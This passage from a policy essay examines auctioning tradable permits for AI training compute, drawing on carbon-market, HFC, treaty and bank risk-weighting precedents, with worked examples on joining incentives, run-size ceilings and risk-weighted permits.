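The price depends heavily on how many permits the government sells. If it sold only 80, C's first bid would be the lowest to succeed and the price would rise to $20 million. If it sold more than 160, every developer would get all it wanted and the price would be zero. With exactly 100 permits, any price between $12 million and $15 million would clear the market, so the rules would have to specify the price.

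All the winners pay the same price in this example, as they do in most emissions auctions. In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid instead. The bids in the table would then raise $2,620 million, but developers would bid less under that rule. MIT Sloan's *Unlocking Greater Value in Carbon Markets* (2024) reports research suggesting that pay-as-bid auctions of emissions permits could still raise more revenue and give companies stronger reasons to invest in greener technology. Developers can also benefit from bidding low under a single price, especially with only four bidders, so the $12 million price assumes honest bidding and is not a forecast.

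The government would need a smart market if it set more than one limit. Suppose two countries run the auction together, with A and B training in the first and C and D in the second. The first country's electricity grid can support only 75 permits' worth of training. The best allocation is now 45 permits for A, 30 for B, 25 for C and 10 for D. A permit costs $12 million in the first country and $8 million in the second. The overall limit accounts for $8 million of the price in both countries, and the grid limit adds $4 million in the first.

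A large training run may also be all or nothing. Suppose A's second bid in the original example is for a run that needs 20 permits and cannot use fewer. Only 10 permits are left after the four highest bids, so the most valuable choice is to sell them to B, which offered $10 million each. But no single price now suits everyone, because B does not want the extra permits above $10 million, and at $10 million or less, A wants 20 more permits and cannot have them.

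European electricity auctions accept all-or-nothing bids because some power stations cannot run at a fraction of their output. The auctions still set a single price, so they sometimes reject an all-or-nothing bid that would have been profitable at that price. AI developers who won only some of the permits they needed could often train a somewhat smaller model or buy the missing permits from another developer after the auction. But with so few bidders, one large all-or-nothing bid could affect a big share of the permits.

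### Auctions in practice

Carbon markets routinely use such single-price auctions. In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), ten north-eastern US states sell allowances that power plants need to emit carbon dioxide. In the June 2026 auction, 55 bidders sought 2.4 times as many allowances as the states offered, according to Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 72* (2026). Bids ranged from $2.69 to $200, and the 46 winning bidders all paid $35 per allowance. The states sold 18,349,699 allowances for $642 million (RGGI, 2026). In September the price rose to $37.65 and revenue passed $1 billion for the first time (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*).

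Registration determines who can bid, and many of the bidders in June did not own power plants. Potomac Economics classed 24 of the 55 bidders as investors, only some of which owned plants. Companies with emissions to cover and their affiliates bought 58 per cent of the allowances. A government selling compute permits would have to decide whether to let outsiders bid. An investor might buy permits to resell, and a campaign group might buy some and leave them unused, which would reduce total training.

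RGGI's limit is also not completely fixed, because the states keep a reserve of extra allowances and release it when demand at a trigger price exceeds the normal supply. RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows that this happened in March 2026, when the trigger price was $18.22. The states offered about 18.2 million allowances and also sold more than 7.8 million from the reserve. That used up the year's reserve, and the price still reached $24.99.

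Suppose the compute auction had a reserve of 20 permits with a trigger price of $10 million. The developers want 120 permits at prices above $10 million, so the government would release the reserve and sell 130. The price would fall from $12 million to $10 million, and permitted training would rise from 1.1 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A reserve makes sense if the main worry is that permits will become too expensive, but it is hard to justify if the government chose the limit because more training would be dangerous.

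A limit can also be so loose that the permits become worthless, as happened in the early years of the European carbon market. In a chapter of Lo, Ostrovsky and Pathak's *New Directions in Market Design* (2026), Estelle Cantillon and Aurélie Slechten write that the price crashed in April 2006, when official figures showed that companies in several countries had emitted far less than their allowances permitted. It fell from nearly 30 euros to about 10 within three days, then drifted towards zero because companies could not save surplus allowances for the market's second phase. Cantillon and Slechten add that the size of the cap is in practice a political decision, because nobody can measure the costs and benefits of pollution precisely enough to calculate the best one. Auctioning permits only allocates the total that politicians choose, so it cannot correct a badly chosen cap.

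An auction sometimes produces no price. In September 2026, New Zealand offered 3.9 million emissions units, with more in reserve, and nobody bid (NZ ETS Auctions, *September 2026 Auction Results*, 2026). The government moved the unsold units to the next auction. New Zealand sets a minimum auction price, so companies may already have had enough units or been able to buy them from one another for less. A compute auction with a minimum price could also get no bids, though this would mean only that the limit was not yet restricting anyone.

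### A permit price without a fixed total

Bornstein and Bedi also call their inference scheme cap-and-trade, but it has no auction and no fixed total. They rejected a limit on compute for developing models as harsh and unrealistic. Still, they appear to prove that tradable permits reduce compute use, and the same mathematics could apply to training.

In the model, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss of x^(−k) because its AI is imperfect. More compute reduces the loss, and k determines how quickly. The company also pays a for each FLOP, mostly for electricity and cooling. It therefore chooses x to make x^(−k) + ax as small as possible, which gives

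x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now suppose the company receives some free permits and can buy or sell permits at a price of b per FLOP. Using one more FLOP costs it a + b, because it must either buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. Its best choice becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

If k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, in arbitrary units, the company's use falls from 10 to 7.07. The number of free permits affects its profit but not how much compute it uses.

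This result takes the permit price as given, but in a real market the price depends on how many permits exist. Suppose there are four identical companies and each receives permits for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each would use 7.07 and try to sell permits for the other 2.93. With no buyers, the price would fall to zero and all four would use 10 again. The government can reduce their use only by issuing fewer than 40 permits in total. If it issued 20, each company would use 5, and the clearing price would be 0.03.

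Bornstein and Bedi's rule for handing out permits does not fix such a total. Each company receives

A = O × B × C,

where O is the number of FLOP the company itself uses, B is a benchmark for energy use per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can make for each company. The permits are in units of power, so companies that use less power per FLOP can perform more FLOP with each one. But a company that performs more FLOP also gets more permits, so the total can grow along with the industry.

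The rule also weakens the incentive to use less. The proof treats each company's allocation as constant. If each FLOP a company used instead immediately earned it permits for another 0.9 FLOP, the company would effectively pay only a tenth of the permit price, and its use would fall from 10 to 9.53 instead of 7.07. A regulator could delay this reward and make it less valuable by basing the allocation on average use over earlier years, but companies would still gain something by using more.

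Bornstein and Bedi chose free permits to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the cost. Their scheme might well reward efficient companies, but it would not guarantee any particular limit on compute. In the four-developer auction, the government fixes the limit first and the bids determine the price.

### Removal and harm

Carbon removal is one of two parts of Raffensperger's auction that have no counterpart in a market for training compute. A company that plants trees takes carbon dioxide out of the air, which offsets someone else's emissions. In the simulation, this allowed emissions of many gases to stay high while the temperature fell.

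Nothing comparable can undo the training of a model. A developer could delete a model in return for new permits, but an inspector could hardly rule out a hidden copy, and the staff would still know how to rebuild it. Destroying chips would reduce future training but leave existing models intact. A government that sold too many permits one year could sell fewer the next, but it could not remove the models developers had already trained.

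The lack of removal does have advantages. Raffensperger's manager has to pay for removal contracts and might well spend more on them than it earns from permits, whereas a compute auction would only bring in money. Removal is also hard to check, since a landowner may take money for trees he would have planted anyway. Credits for cutting emissions abroad have a similar weakness. According to the chapter in Lo and colleagues, the European Union accepted some from 2008 but later phased them out because of doubts about their reliability. A compute market would not have to judge such claims.

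The other missing part is the table of warming coefficients. Scientists can estimate how much a tonne of methane emitted today will warm the planet in 2050, because the warming depends on chemistry and physics. The estimates are uncertain, but Raffensperger suggests choosing cautious values, so the manager could be, say, 99 per cent sure of staying within the limit.

No such table links training compute to harm. A model's danger depends on what its developer trains it to do, how well the developer protects it and who uses it. If regulators had reliable coefficients, they could put them into the program and charge twice as much for a run that was twice as dangerous. The simple compute auction gives every FLOP the same weight, so a run that trains a weather-forecasting model needs as many permits as an equally large run that trains a model to break into computers.

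## Whether an auction changes the incentive to join

The example auction assumed that all four developers would take part. Raffensperger believes that companies would join a market like his by choice. In *A price on warming with a supply chain directed market* (2021), he argues that other climate schemes encourage everyone to say "you first", while his would set off a "me too" rush, in which each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join. He counts this rush as a benefit. Companies that hurry into his market have to pay for their emissions, unlike governments that hurry to file for satellite slots, which are only claiming something for themselves.

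### The case for a "me too" rush

Companies could join before their governments did. A single manager sells all the permits, so a company can buy them even if its country has no law requiring them. Raffensperger imagines a few willing companies setting up the market as an independent non-profit body and then requiring their suppliers to buy permits too. Those suppliers would require the same of their own suppliers. A permit could carry the customer's name, so that a supplier could prove it had paid for the emissions behind a shipment. Governments would join later, once many of their companies were taking part and joining had become politically easier.

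Members would also refuse to trade with non-member companies in any country. Raffensperger knows of no other emissions market with such a rule. Member countries would impose trade sanctions on non-member countries but waive tariffs for participating companies there. The manager would publish the names of companies that stayed out, and consumers could boycott them.

Price gives companies another reason to buy early. The manager offers every permit for sale from the start, so prices should be low while there are few buyers and rise as more companies join. A company that expects its country to join eventually can save money by buying before then. Pressure on outsiders also grows, because each new member is another business that will not deal with them. An outside country also sees its companies paying into a market it has no vote in running.

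Raffensperger argues this but has not tested it. His simulated auctions include bids for the whole world's emissions, so no bidder decides whether to join. He writes that this behaviour still needs to be simulated, and that it is probably impossible to know how willing companies really are until they put up money. The Chicago Climate Exchange showed that some companies will join a binding market voluntarily, but most American companies stayed outside it.

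The rule against trading with outsiders would also work poorly among AI developers. A, B and C could hardly hurt D by refusing to do business with it, because they are mainly its competitors. The pressure would have to come from D's suppliers of chips and data-centre space, or from businesses that use its models.

### When only some developers join

Without a limit, A would use 60 permits' worth of training in the year, B 50, C 30 and D 20, for a total of 160. Suppose the government again offers 110 permits but lets developers choose whether to join. The table shows the result for four possible groups of members, with training measured in permits. Where a range of prices would clear the market, the table gives the lowest.

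| Members | Permits they want at no charge | Clearing price ($ million) | Members' training | Outsiders' training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| A, C and D | 110 | 0 | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| A, B and C | 140 | 10 | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| All four | 160 | 12 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

If only A and D join, there are more permits than they can use, so the price is zero and nobody trains any less. If C joins too, total training still stays at 160, so a market with a fixed limit covering three of the four developers would achieve no more than a registry. If A, B and C join instead, the limit restricts their training but not D's, which adds 20 permits' worth and brings the total to 130.

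The table also shows that joining gets more expensive as membership grows. D can join A at no cost, but if D is the last of the four to join, it gives up unlimited training worth $200 million a year. As a member, it buys 10 permits at $12 million each and gains only $30 million after paying for them, so joining costs it $170 million a year. Being last would cost C $320 million, B $560 million and A $720 million. These figures leave out any value developers place on reducing the shared danger.

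For a rush to continue, the pressure on outsiders therefore has to grow faster than the price of permits. Suppose each member's allies can cost an outsider $60 million a year in lost business. If A, B and C are in, D loses $180 million by staying out and $170 million by joining, so it joins. If A, C and D are in, B also loses $180 million by staying out, but joining would cost it $560 million, so it stays out. Without B, the other three never reach the limit, so a rush could bring in most of the developers without the limit having any effect. On cost alone, those three might prefer to keep B out, because the price of their own permits would rise from zero to $12 million if it joined.

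### Buying later years in advance

Raffensperger would let companies buy permits for periods decades ahead and resell them later. For AI, this would strongly favour whoever joined first. Suppose A and D are the only members when the government sells 110 permits for use five years from now. A buys 90 and D buys 20, at $1 million each. B and C join before the five years are up, and the permits are now worth $12 million each. A sells 40 of its permits and D sells 10, which leaves all four developers with the same amounts as in the original auction. But A has received $480 million from its rivals and D $120 million, while the government has raised $110 million instead of $1,320 million.

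The permits might not be so cheap. If A and D were certain that B and C would join, they would compete for the later permits and push the price towards $12 million. A large discount is likely only while early members doubt that others will follow, or while there are too few of them to compete properly. Cheap permits can reward a company for betting on a rush, but the reward shrinks as the rush becomes more certain.

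Early purchases also make it harder to get the remaining companies to join. B and C would have to buy from a rival, which might refuse to sell to hold them back. Limits on how many permits a company may hold could help, but Raffensperger opposes them because they make it harder to trade. A government running a compute market would have other ways to deal with the problem, but each would also change the incentive to join early.

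The government could scale the limit to membership. The 110 permits are 68.75 per cent of what all four developers would use without a limit, so if only A and D joined, the government would offer them the same percentage of the 80 they would use, or 55 permits. The price would be $12 million from the start, and total training would fall to 135. When B and C joined, the government would issue another 55 permits, which A could not have bought in advance. But A would lose $720 million a year by joining early and D would lose $170 million, so each would again have reason to wait. The government would also have to estimate how much each new member would otherwise have trained, and a developer could raise that estimate by training more before it joined.

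Making permits expire after a year prevents stockpiling and so removes one reward for joining early, but it does not stop A from buying permits dated for later years. With only A and D in the market, 30 permits are left over each year. If permits never expired, A could buy the spare ones for almost nothing and have 120 after four years, more than the government issues in a year. Members could then train well above the limit when B and C joined.

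The government could instead sell permits one year at a time. B and C would then compete on equal terms whenever they joined, and nobody could build up a cheap stock of permits by joining earlier. But developers planning data centres would have less idea of what future permits would cost. As a compromise, the government could sell a tenth of each later year's permits in advance. In this example that is 11 permits, enough to reveal a price but too few for a buyer to control the market.

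### Free permits and the race for a record

Most governments have found it easier to win companies' support with free permits than with cheap early sales. Free allocation is common in the early stages of carbon markets, where it eases worries about foreign competition and helps companies accept the scheme (Cantillon and Slechten, in Lo and colleagues). The table compares what joining a complete market would cost each developer per year under three arrangements. The permit price is $12 million, and each developer does the same amount of training under all three.

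| Developer | Auction ($ million) | Free permits in proportion to past use ($ million) | Auction with the revenue shared equally ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 225 | 390 |
| B | 560 | 147.5 | 230 |
| C | 320 | 72.5 | gains 10 |
| D | 170 | 5 | gains 160 |
| Total | 1,770 | 450 | 450 |

Under free allocation, A receives 41.25 permits and has to buy only 8.75 more. D receives 13.75, uses 10 and sells the rest, which almost makes up for the training it gives up. The remaining $450 million is the value of the training that no longer takes place. For getting companies to join willingly, free permits work better than an auction whose revenue goes to the treasury.

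The trouble starts earlier, once developers know that past use will count, because they then have the same reason to build up a record as the surf clam boat owners did. Suppose D doubles its training from 20 to 40 permits' worth in the government's baseline year. Its allocation rises from 13.75 permits to 24.4. At $12 million each, the extra permits are worth about $128 million a year, or $640 million if the allocation lasts for five years. If all four developers double their training, nobody gains a larger share, but total training in the baseline year rises from 160 to 320 permits' worth.

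The United States faced this problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), strong greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A law passed in December 2020 requires an 85 per cent cut in their production and consumption by 2036. The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2023) bases a company's share of the allowances for 2024 to 2028 on its average production or consumption in its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. The company must also have produced or imported HFCs in 2021 or 2022. The EPA had used the same baseline for 2023. Because the baseline ended a year before the law passed, companies could not increase their shares by importing more after it passed.

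IGas sued the EPA to have its 2020 activity counted. According to the brief from IGas (2024), the EPA had left out 2020 because it thought stockpiling and the pandemic had distorted the figures. IGas called this speculation and argued that companies had reason to stockpile long before Congress showed any interest in the law. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), rejected the challenge. But the company's argument points to a weakness in any cut-off date, because firms may see a limit coming years before a government proposes one.

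An early cut-off date would cause more trouble in AI than it did for refrigerants. Public debate about compute limits was well under way by the summer of 2026, so a baseline safe from inflated records would probably have to end in 2025 or earlier. By the time permits were issued, some of the largest developers of 2025 might have fallen behind, and a company that had since reached the frontier would receive very few permits. A later baseline would be more accurate but would give developers time to inflate their records.

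An auction avoids the problem because past training earns nothing. Raffensperger would go further and consider charging companies for emissions since some past year, such as 2010, and suggests that a credible threat to do this could persuade them to cut emissions before the market opened. A government could announce that developers will eventually have to buy permits for everything they train from now on. Developers would take that seriously only if they expected later governments to carry it out.

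Sharing the auction revenue equally among members would lower the cost of joining without rewarding past training. But it would pay D $160 million a year just to be a member, and a company with no real plans to train a frontier model would have even more reason to register. The government would then need rules about who counts as a developer. Shares in proportion to each company's training would restore the incentive to train more.

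### What a law can and cannot compel

The HFC companies had to join, because the law required an allowance for every unit they produced or imported. A law requiring compute permits would likewise force developers within one country to join. If A, B, C and D were all American, total training would fall to 110 whether the government auctioned the permits or gave them away. Developers facing large costs could no longer stay out, but they would have reason to lobby against the law or for a looser limit.

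Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models treaties between countries that no outside party can enforce. It finds that when many countries share the resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do anyway. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) reaches a similar result. In its simplest model, a country acting alone takes account only of its own share of the damage from its emissions, so each of ten equal countries sets a carbon price at a tenth of the best level for the world.

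Countries could do better by forming a coalition, but large coalitions are unstable. Suppose each unit of emissions cut by any country is worth $1 to every country, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2 dollars. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it over $1 per extra unit. A coalition of m countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member cuts m units. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit and the others cut m − 1 each. The table gives each country's payoff, leaving out the benefit from other outsiders' cuts, which is the same whether or not the member leaves.

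| Coalition members | Payoff from staying ($) | Payoff from leaving ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |

A member of a four-country coalition does better by leaving and benefiting from the other three's emissions cuts. This matches Nordhaus's finding that only coalitions of two or three identical countries are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be only a fifth of the best level.

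The result is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because most frontier training takes place in the United States and China. A stable coalition of two might be enough. However, the model leaves out rivalry. In the table, a country loses half a dollar by leaving a pair. If getting ahead of the other country were worth more than that, it would leave. The value each government places on being ahead in AI may therefore matter more than the number of countries.

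A treaty can also gain members by requiring little of them. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a climate treaty must at once get countries to join, make them comply and require substantial cuts. Almost every country joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992 and complied with it, but it did not require them to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required modest cuts from some countries. Canada ratified it, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target. Russia joined with a larger allowance than it needed, much as A and D can join the compute market while there are permits to spare.

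Kyoto's penalty was also weak. A country that exceeded its target had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent of it, in the next period. But it could demand a generous target for that period before agreeing to take part, so in practice it set its own penalty.

### Clubs and access to chips

Nordhaus's solution is a club that penalises countries for staying out. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they imported from non-members. He estimated that, with a 2 per cent tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by being the only country outside. In his model, low tariffs could attract most countries as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton. The tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, unlike many other sanctions, which governments are reluctant to use because they hurt both sides.

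Barrett doubts that broad trade penalties would work so smoothly. A penalty has to be severe to change a country's decision, but the more severe it is, the less likely other countries are to carry it out. The target might also see it as illegitimate and retaliate. He has more confidence in the narrower threat in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members may not trade those chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat was believable because cutting off an outsider would also stop production from moving there, and by 2008 members had never had to carry it out.

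Advanced chips could play a similar part in an AI agreement. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import large numbers of the best chips only if they regulated frontier training to an agreed standard. Stockpiling would not easily protect a country from losing access, because newer chips soon make older ones uncompetitive. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies in the United States and allied countries. The agreed standard could include joining a permit market. Members would still want the chips under a training limit, because they also need them for inference.

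The threat to withhold chips would be credible for much the same reason as the trade threat in the Montreal Protocol. Countries that had accepted a limit would not want to supply a "compute haven" where developers could escape it. But refusing to sell chips loses revenue, while a tariff raises it. The members would have to share that loss, or the country with the most chips to sell might seek exceptions.

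Access to chips would also give some countries a much stronger reason to join than others. It would matter a lot to countries that import large numbers of them, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though Belfield expects that they might resent the condition. When he wrote, American export controls already denied China the most advanced chips, so members could not threaten to cut off its supply, but they could offer to relax the controls if it joined. That offer would lose value as China made better chips, smuggled more of them or learned to train with fewer. Access to chips would put little pressure on the United States, which controls much of the supply.

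Even countries willing to join might quarrel over the proceeds. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries with a gain of 300 to share. If each takes 100, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. He therefore prefers an agreement on a single carbon price to one that divides a total among countries. Countries in a joint compute auction would not have to divide the permits in advance, but they would have to agree on who gets the money. If developers A and B were in one country and C and D in another, A and B would pay $960 million and C and D $360 million. An equal split would leave the first country with $300 million less than its own developers had paid. The governments would have less to argue about if each country kept its own developers' payments.

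### Leakage and the American lead

A limit in some countries can also increase training in others. When A, B and C are members, they train 30 permits' worth less than they would like. Suppose D wins some of their customers as a result and raises its own training from 20 to 30. The total is then 140, and D's increase has offset a third of the members' cut. A company could also avoid the limit by moving its training, or its headquarters, to a country without one.

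The Montreal Protocol reduced leakage by limiting both each country's production and its consumption, which Barrett defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that stopped making a chemical could not simply import it instead. An equivalent rule for AI would require permits for any model offered to customers in member countries, wherever the developer had trained it. A company that moved abroad to avoid buying permits would then lose those customers. The rule would not affect a government or company that trained a model only for its own use.

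Linking markets in several countries would leave developers fewer places to move to. However, according to the chapter in Lo and colleagues, linked markets need similar aims, and political or economic shocks in one spread to the others. If the United States and China ran a joint auction and one withdrew, the other's developers would hold permits for a limit that no longer covered their main rivals.

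China could also gain on the United States while only American developers faced a limit. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. If the United States halted its frontier development, the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, which is only one round of annual permits. Catching up would take longer than the lead suggests because much of China's progress comes from using algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It should take longer still under a permit market, because American training would continue at a reduced level.

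The AI Futures Project still favours starting with a slowdown in the United States. China might follow with its own rules, and if it came close to overtaking the United States, American developers could speed up again. Slower progress would also give developers more time to secure their models, since moving faster does little for the American lead if Chinese agents can steal the results. The group thinks an American slowdown could provide about a year of extra time at most, whereas an international agreement could provide several years and perhaps decades.

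An option to speed up again would weaken an advance sale of permits. Developers would pay little for permits to train in five years if the government might abandon the limit after one. Cheap early permits are supposed to start Raffensperger's rush, but they would then be cheap because developers might never need them.

### The four joining problems under an auction

An auction deals with some of the problems of voluntary registries better than others, and much depends on whether a law requires permits.

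| Problem | Auction that developers may join | Auction that a national law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for others | Joining costs nothing while permits are plentiful, but the largest developers have most reason to wait once they are scarce | Companies cannot wait, but other countries can |
| Members with little to lose | Developers that give up least join first, though they receive no free permits to sell | Every developer the law covers must take part |
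| Hurrying to stake a claim | Past training earns nothing, but cheap permits for later years can start a rush | The same risk remains unless the government sells permits year by year |
| More members, same total | Training may not fall until the largest developers join | Training falls within the country, but some of it may move abroad |

Most of the advantages in the right-hand column come from the law and would remain if the government gave the permits away. The auction helps mainly with the second and third problems. A developer that has to buy its permits cannot join just to get a surplus to sell, as some power companies did in the sulphur market, and it gains nothing by training more before the market opens. But an auction also makes joining more expensive than free permits would, so a government that relies on one needs a law even more.

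## What one permit should count

A law that requires every developer to hold permits must also define what each permit covers. This is easy in a carbon market, because carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within about a year, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Ten plants that emit 100 tonnes each also do the same damage as one plant that emits 1,000, so once a government has chosen the total, it need not care who ends up with the permits.

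### One large run or eleven small ones

FLOP also add up, but the same total may carry different risks depending on how it is divided among training runs. The 110 permits in the example auction, each for 10²⁵ FLOP, would allow eleven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or one run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The single larger run would probably produce a much more capable model, which could carry very different risks from the eleven smaller models together.

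Suppose the expected harm from a run of C FLOP is proportional to C^a, for some number a. If developers divide a total of T FLOP equally among n runs, the combined harm is proportional to

n × (T / n)^a = T^a × n^(1−a).

When a is 1, the number of runs doesn't affect the total risk, and compute behaves like carbon. When a is 2, the single large run carries eleven times as much risk as the eleven small ones together. When a is ½, the small runs together carry about 3.3 times as much risk as the large one.

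Nobody knows the value of a, and it probably depends on the kind of danger. If the worry is a system that its own developer cannot control, the largest run may be almost all that matters. If a model of 10²⁶ FLOP is already useful to criminals, the number of models matters too, because each of eleven developers has a model to protect from theft. Risk may also jump at some threshold rather than rise smoothly with compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter, but would not use it alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. A permit market would rely on compute more heavily, because compute alone would determine what a developer pays.

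Trade makes the problem worse if a is above 1. If the government gave each of the four developers 27.5 permits and banned trading, no run could exceed 2.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the auction, developer A wins 50 permits and can use them all on one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The total is the same, but the largest possible run has nearly doubled. Permits go to whoever values them most, which may well be the developer planning the most ambitious model.

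### Hot spots in pollution markets

The same problem arises with pollutants that do most of their damage near the source. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that harm people downwind, so a tonne emitted near a large city does more damage than one emitted in a thinly populated area. If plants near the city buy permits from remote plants, total emissions stay fixed but the city's air gets worse, making it what economists call a hot spot.

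As a remedy, Montgomery's 1972 paper proposed permits for pollution at particular places. Suppose regulators monitor the air in one town. Each tonne from plant E raises the reading by 2 units, and each tonne from plant F raises it by 1, so E needs two of the town's permits per tonne and F needs one. If F cuts its emissions by 20 tonnes, it can sell 20 permits, which allow E to emit 10 tonnes more. The plants have traded tonnes at a ratio of two to one, and the reading is unchanged. With ordinary one-tonne permits, E could have emitted 20 tonnes more, and the reading would have risen by 20 units.

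If there are several towns, each has its own permits and price. Montgomery's proof covers this case too, but in practice a plant might have to buy permits in a dozen small markets, some with hardly any sellers.

In the American sulphur market, one allowance covered one ton of emissions anywhere in the country. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018), Ron Chan and colleagues compared the health damage from the 10.2 million tons that power plants emitted in 2002 with the damage if each plant had emitted only what its own allowances covered. They estimated that trading raised the damage by $2.4 billion, because plants west of the Mississippi sold allowances to plants in the more crowded east. They also estimated that the programme saved about $210 million in compliance costs that year compared with a uniform emissions standard. The two estimates use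 different baselines, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the extra damage was more than ten times the saving. The benefits of the overall cut in emissions still far exceeded the harm from trading.

In a compute market, the hot spot would be a model instead of a town. Trading ratios are hard to apply to compute because each tonne from plant E adds 2 units to the reading however much E emits, while the danger from another 10²⁵ FLOP depends on how large the training run already is, what the developer is training and how well it protects the resulting model.

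### Ceilings on runs and on holders

The simplest remedy is a maximum size for each run. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls for hard caps on the compute used to train AI and to run it. The accompanying *Appendixes* suggest a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model, which is the top of the range in *How to Catch a GPU* (10²⁴ to 10²⁷).

Neither figure would be much use alongside an auction of 110 permits. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would rule out only a run that used almost all the permits. A ceiling of 10²⁴ is a tenth of a single permit, so no frontier developer would have a reason to bid. A ceiling of 2 × 10²⁶ would force A to divide its 50 permits among at least three models. That would limit both the total and the largest run. But A may value its permits at $30 million each because it wants one large model, and with a ceiling it would get less from them and bid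 less.

A developer could also try to get around the ceiling by training a model to the limit, stopping, and calling the rest of the training a new run, or by training several models and merging their parameters. The ceiling therefore has to apply to all the compute used to make a model, however many runs that took.

Limiting how many permits each developer may hold is easier to administer but does less to reduce concentration. Suppose the limit is 40. A then wins 40 permits in the auction, B gets the other 10 with its second bid, and the clearing price falls from $12 million to $10 million. But A can still use all 40 in one run, and two developers could pool their permits to train a jointly owned model with more than 40. The limit is more useful for stopping one bidder from dominating the market.

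### Weighting permits by risk

Christoph would make the number of permits depend on risk as well as compute. In his scheme,

permits owed = compute × risk weight,

with compute measured here in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer plans a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 40 units. With strong safeguards and a weight of 0.8, it owes 32 permits, which cost $384 million at $12 million each. With poor safeguards and a weight of 1.5, it owes 60 permits and pays $720 million. It would therefore be willing to spend up to $336 million on the security and testing that would lower its weight. An ordinary permit offers no such reward.

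The weights also mean that a fixed number of permits no longer fixes the total amount of training compute. If every developer had a weight of 0.8, 110 permits would allow 1.375 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, and at 1.5 they would allow only 7.3 × 10²⁶. This variation is intended, provided the weights are right. But if evaluators gradually became more lenient and the typical weight fell from 1 to 0.8 without any improvement in safety, training could grow by 25 per cent while the official limit stayed the same.

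The weights also don't prevent concentration unless they rise with the size of the run. If every run has the same weight, one run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs as many permits as eleven runs of 10²⁶. Suppose the first 50 units of a run count once and any further units count double. A run of 110 units would then need 50 + 120 = 170 permits, more than the government is selling, and the largest run anyone could cover would be 80 units. Developers would have a strong reason to present a large run as two small ones, which is one of the difficulties Christoph expects.

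He says that independent evaluations would inform the weight but doesn't say who would turn them into a number. Presumably the regulator would. But a developer needs permits before it trains, and evaluators can test the model only afterwards. The regulator could score the developer's security and procedures in advance, or it could apply a weight of 1.5 to every developer at first and return permits to those whose models passed. In the example, it would return 28 of the 60 permits, but other developers would have gone without those 28 for the length of the run.

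Christoph cites bank regulation as a precedent, and its history is a fair guide to what can go wrong. The Basel Accord of 1988, an agreement among banking supervisors, required a bank to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. A $100 loan to a company was weighted at 100 per cent and needed $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage was weighted at 50 per cent and needed only $4. A 2004 revision let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, subject to supervisors' approval.

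In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that used their own models to estimate risk. The banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. They also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests that they knew. Risk weights chosen by officials have failed too. European rules gave euro-area government debt a weight of zero, and in 2012 private holders of Greek bonds lost more than half of their face value.

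In 2017 the supervisors agreed that a bank's own models may not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. With the same floor and a standard weight of 1.5, the developer in the example could not get a weight below about 1.09, so it would owe 43.5 permits instead of 32. The floor limits the damage from a false score, but it also limits the reward for real safety work.

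Christoph's evaluators would be independent, which avoids the worst of the German experience as long as developers do not choose and pay them. But bank supervisors can check their weights much more easily, because thousands of loans go bad every year and a weight that is too low shows up in the data. There are only a few frontier models, and there is no record of the harms that matter most, so a wrong weight could go unnoticed for years. Christoph argues that imperfect pricing is better than none, which may be true, but a ceiling on each model is safer protection against a single very dangerous run because it does not depend on anyone's score.

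### What belongs in the total

Permits, ceilings and weights all require a figure for the compute used to develop a model. In 2024, the way developers calculated that figure made little difference. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, since fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent.

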